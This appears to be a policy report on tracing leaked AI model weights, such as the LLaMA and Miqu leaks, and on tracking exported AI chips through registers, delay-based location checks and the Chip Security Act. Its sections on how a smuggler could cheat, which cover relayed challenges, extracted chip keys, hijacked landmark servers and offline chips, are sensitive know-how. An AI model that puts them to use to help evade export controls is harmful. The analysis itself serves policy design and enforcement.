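The leaked LLaMA files contained a clue to the leaker's identity. A developer known as shawwn, who was downloading the torrent, told The Verge that it included a working link to Meta's server. He believed that Meta had sent the link to the leaker, who included it by accident, and that Meta could look up who had received it. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* also reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files. Meta doesn't seem to have named anyone publicly. The link marked the copy as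 one recipient's, but the leaker could have removed it by deleting one small file.

Meta closed the link within two hours of shawwn publicising it. He started work on a replacement and had the weights on his own mirror about 90 minutes later. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta was filing takedown requests, and the model-hosting site Hugging Face removed copies. On 20 March a contractor for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about shawwn's download script. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories because it alleged that most copies of the script infringed in the same way.

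These requests made the weights harder to find, but they couldn't stop the torrent. In June, two senators wrote to Meta that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse After 'Leak'*, 2023).

### The Miqu leak

Mistral responded very differently when one of its models leaked. On about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People soon suspected that the model came from Mistral, partly because it used the same prompt format as the company's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*.

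Mensch said the leaked copy was watermarked, but he didn't say that the watermark had identified the employee. Mistral had given the model to only a few customers, so it might have found the source by asking them. The case therefore doesn't show that Mistral used the watermark to trace the leak.

Mistral left the files up. On the model's page, Mensch suggested that the poster "might consider attribution". According to one user in the discussion that followed, Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, people had by then converted the compressed files back to a larger format several times. More than a year later, in April 2025, miqudev's page *miqu-1-70b* still listed all three original files.

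Other people also built on the leak. The Hugging Face page *miquliz 120b GGUF*, still online in August 2026, hosts a merger of Miqu with another model and carries a warning that it is based on a leaked asset with no licence. Mistral never asked for a takedown, so Miqu's continued availability doesn't show that a request would have failed. But to remove the model now, a company would also have to find the models derived from it, many of which have other names.

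### Copies that stay private

Both leaks were easy to discover because the leakers wanted people to have the models. If a foreign laboratory used a stolen model only for its own research, the developer would have no copy to compare with its own model and no way to send it secret questions. Investigators might learn of the copy from an informant, an intercepted message or a seized computer, and only then could they use a fingerprint to confirm what it was.

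A laboratory that has stolen a model could also use it to train a new one by distillation and release only the new one. Zhu and colleagues deliberately designed their tests to treat a distilled model as independent, since its weights started from a different random initialization. The new model may answer somewhat like the original, but that is weak evidence of theft when any customer could have collected the original's answers through the API and trained on them.

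Tracing is more likely to deter a customer's employee than a state. An employee who leaks one of ten individually marked copies risks dismissal, a lawsuit and perhaps prosecution. A state willing to break into a developer's network has little to fear from an indictment, because its agents can avoid arrest by staying at home. Sanctions could still hurt companies that use the model.

Tracing can't bring the weights back, but it may show the developer which server or customer the copy came from, so the developer can fix the weakness before training its next model.

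## Tracing chips after delivery

An AI chip can change owners many times after it leaves the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia sells some chips directly, some through server builders, and some through a few large distributors that supply small resellers around the world. Each seller knows its own customer but often doesn't know who buys the chip next. An American seller generally isn't liable for a later diversion unless the seller knew that the reseller planned it. The export rules also bind foreign resellers, but American officials may need another government's help to see those resellers' records.

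### Registers and transfer notices

A seller's records can identify the first buyer of a chip that turns up in the wrong place. After servers containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly turned up in Shanghai, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said on 30 November 2026 that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Investigators therefore knew whom to question, but only after someone had found the servers.

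The think tank CNAS has proposed that companies notify the US government when they export AI chips and when the chips change owners. BIS could use these notices to keep a register, by serial number, of who holds each chip. If a Malaysian company resold 400 chips, BIS would learn the new owner's name and could look into that owner before the next sale. If one of the chips later appeared in China, the last registered owner would have to explain how it got there.

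A smuggler can defeat the register by withholding or falsifying reports. The Malaysian company could sell the chips to a broker in Shenzhen and file nothing, and the register would still list them in Malaysia. Or it could falsely report a sale to a Thai company. BIS could ask the Thai company to confirm that it had received the chips, but a front company would say yes. Avellar and Grunewald think document checks alone would catch only smugglers of low or moderate skill.

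A register makes false papers harder to maintain. Two companies can't both be registered as the owner of the same chip, and a repair request from anyone other than the registered owner is a reason to investigate. BIS doesn't have this information today. Its export filings show how many chips a company has received, but not how many it still has, and its ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only data centres with a special approval, Data Center Validated End User status, must keep such logs and report twice a year.

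The register would also need updating when chips move for legitimate reasons. In April 2026 a Malaysian landlord ended its data-centre contract with Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for suspected diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The contract covered 68.4 megawatts of capacity, and any servers at the site would have had to move.

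To check the entries, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. As with a random inspection, 44 requests would almost certainly expose a company that was missing 10% of its chips. Removing a few chips shouldn't disrupt a data centre much, because staff already replace faulty ones. At one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100 and H100 chips, staff replaced about 0.45% a year.

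A parcel sent from another country could still meet the deadline, since a courier can fly from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore require an established carrier such as FedEx, to make it harder for the owner to hide where the parcel came from. The embassy would also need staff who could recognise a replica or a swapped label.

### Measuring distance by delay

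A chip can help prove its own location if it is running and connected to the internet. GPS is unsuitable because its signals often can't get through data-centre walls and people can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative is delay-based location verification, which IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed in 2024. IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The method adds a clock to the signed-reply test that lets an inspector tell a real chip from a replica:

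1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. When the number comes back signed with the chip's secret key, the server stops the clock and checks the signature.
3. The server converts the time into a maximum distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so each millisecond allows at most 100 kilometres.
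4. It repeats the test and keeps the fastest reply, because a busy network can add delay but can't remove any.

For example, Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore in 12 milliseconds, it is within 1,200 kilometres of the server, so it can't be in Shenzhen. Other parts of China are closer, such as Sanya, on the island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Ruling out Sanya requires a reply in under 20 milliseconds.

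A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Its owner could also have added the delay on purpose. The test can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside. It works best if the rules make the owner responsible for producing a fast reply.

Signals rarely take the shortest path, and routers add delay, so the table assumes a reply takes twice as long as the theoretical minimum.

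| Where the chip is | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply | Reply at twice the minimum | Does that reply rule out Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | 320 km | 3 ms | 6 ms | Yes |
| Jakarta | 890 km | 9 ms | 18 ms | Yes |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14 ms | 29 ms | No |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 52 ms | No |

A data centre that really is in Bangkok would fail this test, so it needs a closer landmark. On the same assumption, the distance from the landmark to the chip must be less than half the distance from the landmark to the nearest forbidden place. This is easy in Kuala Lumpur but much harder near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need replies within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

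The chip also takes time to sign its reply. If signing took 30 milliseconds, no chip could pass the Shenzhen test unless the server subtracted that time. A smuggler who found a way to sign instantly could then use the 30 milliseconds to hide up to 3,000 kilometres of distance. Radio links and some new kinds of fibre carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would set the limit for Shenzhen at 17 milliseconds instead of 26.

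IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers, at about $25,000 each per year, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or at most about the price of 360 H100s. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of updating the chips' firmware at under $1 million. CSET's September 2026 study, *Tracking AI Chips*, is a little more cautious and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It concludes that the best system would combine these timing checks with physical inspections to follow up leads.

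### Trials and Nvidia's software

Researchers have made a basic version of the method work on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reports that the demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, so a full system might not need many new machines. Transformer gives no figure for the method's accuracy.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test on rented cloud chips. The researchers used reply times to draw a circle around each of many internet probes, and rejected any claimed location outside the area where the circles overlapped. This gives only a rough location. Of the 169 probes that responded, one replied in under a millisecond, which is too fast for a signal from its distant registered location. Its operator had evidently registered it in the wrong place. The method discards such outliers, but an enforcement system would need probes whose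 positions someone had checked.

Nvidia has developed location software too. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate which country a chip was in. Nvidia now offers Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their own servers to monitor their chips' health and location.

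Fleet Intelligence may not check location independently. In its technical introduction, Nvidia describes grouping machines by the site where the customer enrolled them, and doesn't mention timing signals. The software checks chips' identities cryptographically, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can monitor the H100 and H200, which appear in many of the smuggling cases, but it can't verify that they are genuine.

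Nvidia used to let customers decide whether to use this software. In November 2026 it began requiring cloud companies in South-East Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners. On 30 November it extended the requirement to some AI cloud providers elsewhere outside the United States, so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 processors. That is less than 1% of the "tens of millions" it says are in service in approved countries, although many of the others may be less powerful models.

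Korea JoongAng Daily, citing TechCrunch, reports that the software doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself. Nvidia says in its introduction to the software that it sends readings to a cloud service Nvidia manages. Both accounts can be true if customers control who sees their data, but then an alert may reach only the customer, who could be the smuggler.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, quotes him describing their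 reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. But its decision weeks later to make some customers use tracking software suggests that he was broadly right.

### How a smuggler could cheat

Forwarding the challenge to another country wouldn't help a smuggler. A computer in Singapore could pass the random number to a chip in Shenzhen and return the signed reply, but the 2,600-kilometre trip each way would delay the reply. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use fast private lines to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This could fool a system that estimates a chip's location from typical internet delays, but not one that relies on the maximum speed a signal can travel.

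A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could beat the test. An ordinary computer in Singapore could use the key to answer every challenge on time while the chip worked in Shenzhen. In 2025 researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract similar keys from some Intel server processors. The attack reads the server's memory, so it doesn't expose a key kept inside an Nvidia chip. Each chip also has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip unless a design flaw exposed all the keys. An inspector who visited the registered address would also find that the chip was missing.

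An intruder could also take over a landmark server and record false times. CSET recommends that an outside organisation certified by BIS run the servers, which would avoid giving the job to a company that profits from selling the chips.

The easiest way to avoid the test is to disconnect the chip, since chips also go offline for innocent reasons. At an annual replacement rate of 0.45%, an honest company with 10,000 chips would take about 45 out of service each year. If 500 stopped responding in one week, faulty chips couldn't explain it, but a power cut might, so BIS would have to send an inspector or ask for some of the chips.

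Some secure data centres never connect to the internet. For these, Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm that they are still together. A smuggler could evade this check only by moving the whole group together.

The biggest gap in tracing is before installation. A chip can't respond to a server until it is switched on, and in most known cases the smugglers allegedly diverted the chips before anyone at the declared site had done that. Until then, agents have to rely on inspections or hidden trackers. BIS could require each chip to respond from its registered site within, say, 60 days of delivery, which would at least reveal that a shipment had gone missing. But prosecutors say the rush of Super Micro servers to China took about three weeks, so all of the servers would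 have shipped before any deadline was missed.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill. It was not yet law as of 4 December 2026.

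The bill would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". The first version allowed only 180 days, but the June version published by the House Rules Committee (2026) kept the one-year deadline. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the requirement may not apply until December 2027, and it would apparently not apply to chips already abroad unless someone transferred them again.

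The act doesn't require timing checks. Commerce could instead choose periodic audits, signed statements from companies or location trackers. Signed statements would be the weakest choice, because the smuggler in the Houston case signed one. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. If Commerce chose audits, it would have to add those conditions itself to stop companies from preparing.

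Commerce would also have a year to write a rule on reporting. The March text, which Rehman quotes, would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, that a chip has not been illegally diverted. It would also require reports of evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable a mechanism or feed it a false location. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer, describes a narrower duty on chipmakers to report chips they suspect have reached prohibited users.

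The March wording would produce more reports, because a chip would count just for staying silent. With a million covered chips, ordinary replacements alone could lead to 4,500 silent chips a year. BIS would need a quick way to set these aside, such as checking a repair record against the register. It would also need to know who was responsible for each report. CSET recommends giving that responsibility to one organisation that follows a chip through every change of owner.

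The bill lets Commerce keep a register of where every exported chip is and who uses it, but doesn't require one. Without a register, officials could learn that a chip was in Malaysia but not whether it was in the right building. Commerce would study stronger mechanisms for up to two years and could then take another two to require them, so they might not be in place until about 2030.

Complying shouldn't be very expensive for the industry as a whole. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) expects it to cost private companies less in total than the federal threshold for a large mandate, which is a little over $200 million a year.

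### Objections to tracking

Nvidia has argued that built-in controls would create security holes. In 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that secret backdoors are always dangerous vulnerabilities. A timing check doesn't have to be secret, and it doesn't let anyone read the customer's data or control the chip. But any software that answers messages from outside can contain bugs, and spies would want access to a register of where all the advanced chips are.

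In October 2026, Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 restricted B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava could see the chips because someone had left an Nvidia monitoring tool reachable from outside the network. The finding was useful to American investigators, but an honest data centre that made the same mistake would also expose its hardware to anyone who looked. Lava couldn't tell where the chips were, because a network address doesn't identify a building.

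Foreign customers may also distrust chips that report their location to Americans. Transformer describes the fear that they will buy from Huawei instead. Huawei's chips are still well behind Nvidia's, and Nvidia's decision to require tracking from foreign cloud companies suggests that Nvidia expects most of them to accept it. Customers might have less reason to accept tracking if Chinese chips caught up.

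China has objected to built-in controls. In 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether the H20 had backdoors, which Nvidia denied. American tracking rules could strengthen these suspicions and cost Nvidia lawful sales in China, though it has less to lose there since it stopped shipping H200s in November 2026. China's objection doesn't matter for chips that Chinese buyers aren't allowed to have.

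Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, because companies install chips inside servers in complicated and often opaque facilities. This is a good argument against tracking every chip's exact position continuously, but a daily check on which country a chip is in is much simpler. For a million chips, the landmark servers would have to handle about 12 checks a second in total.

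### Responding to a misplaced chip

If a missing chip turns up in a country that cooperates with the United States, local officers may be able to seize it. They won't be able to in China, so investigators there have to concentrate on whoever sent the chip. If a chip last responded from a data centre in Malaysia on 3 March and is found in Shanghai in April, investigators can ask for that data centre's access logs and shipping records for the weeks in between. BIS can blacklist the seller, and the chip maker can refuse the seller's further orders and withhold repairs and technical support from the new owner.

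None of these measures stops the chip from working. Nvidia chose not to give its monitoring software a way to disable chips because it wanted to avoid concerns about remote shutdown (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*).

The Chip Security Act wouldn't change this. According to the passage quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a supporters' guide, nobody may read the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The guide claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but a chip maker could still add either feature voluntarily.

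Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. If each licence lasted 30 days, for example, a smuggled chip would stop being useful within a month, even in Shenzhen, unless its new owner could get round the check.

Requiring licences would also do much more damage than location checks when something went wrong, because a failed licence check could shut down an honest data centre, while a failed location check leaves it running during an investigation. An attacker who blocked the licence servers could stop thousands of legitimate chips, and one who stole the key that signs the licences could keep smuggled chips running. Foreign governments would have to accept that US officials could switch off their data centres. Nvidia's warnings about security and customer trust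 are much more convincing against this proposal than against a timing check.
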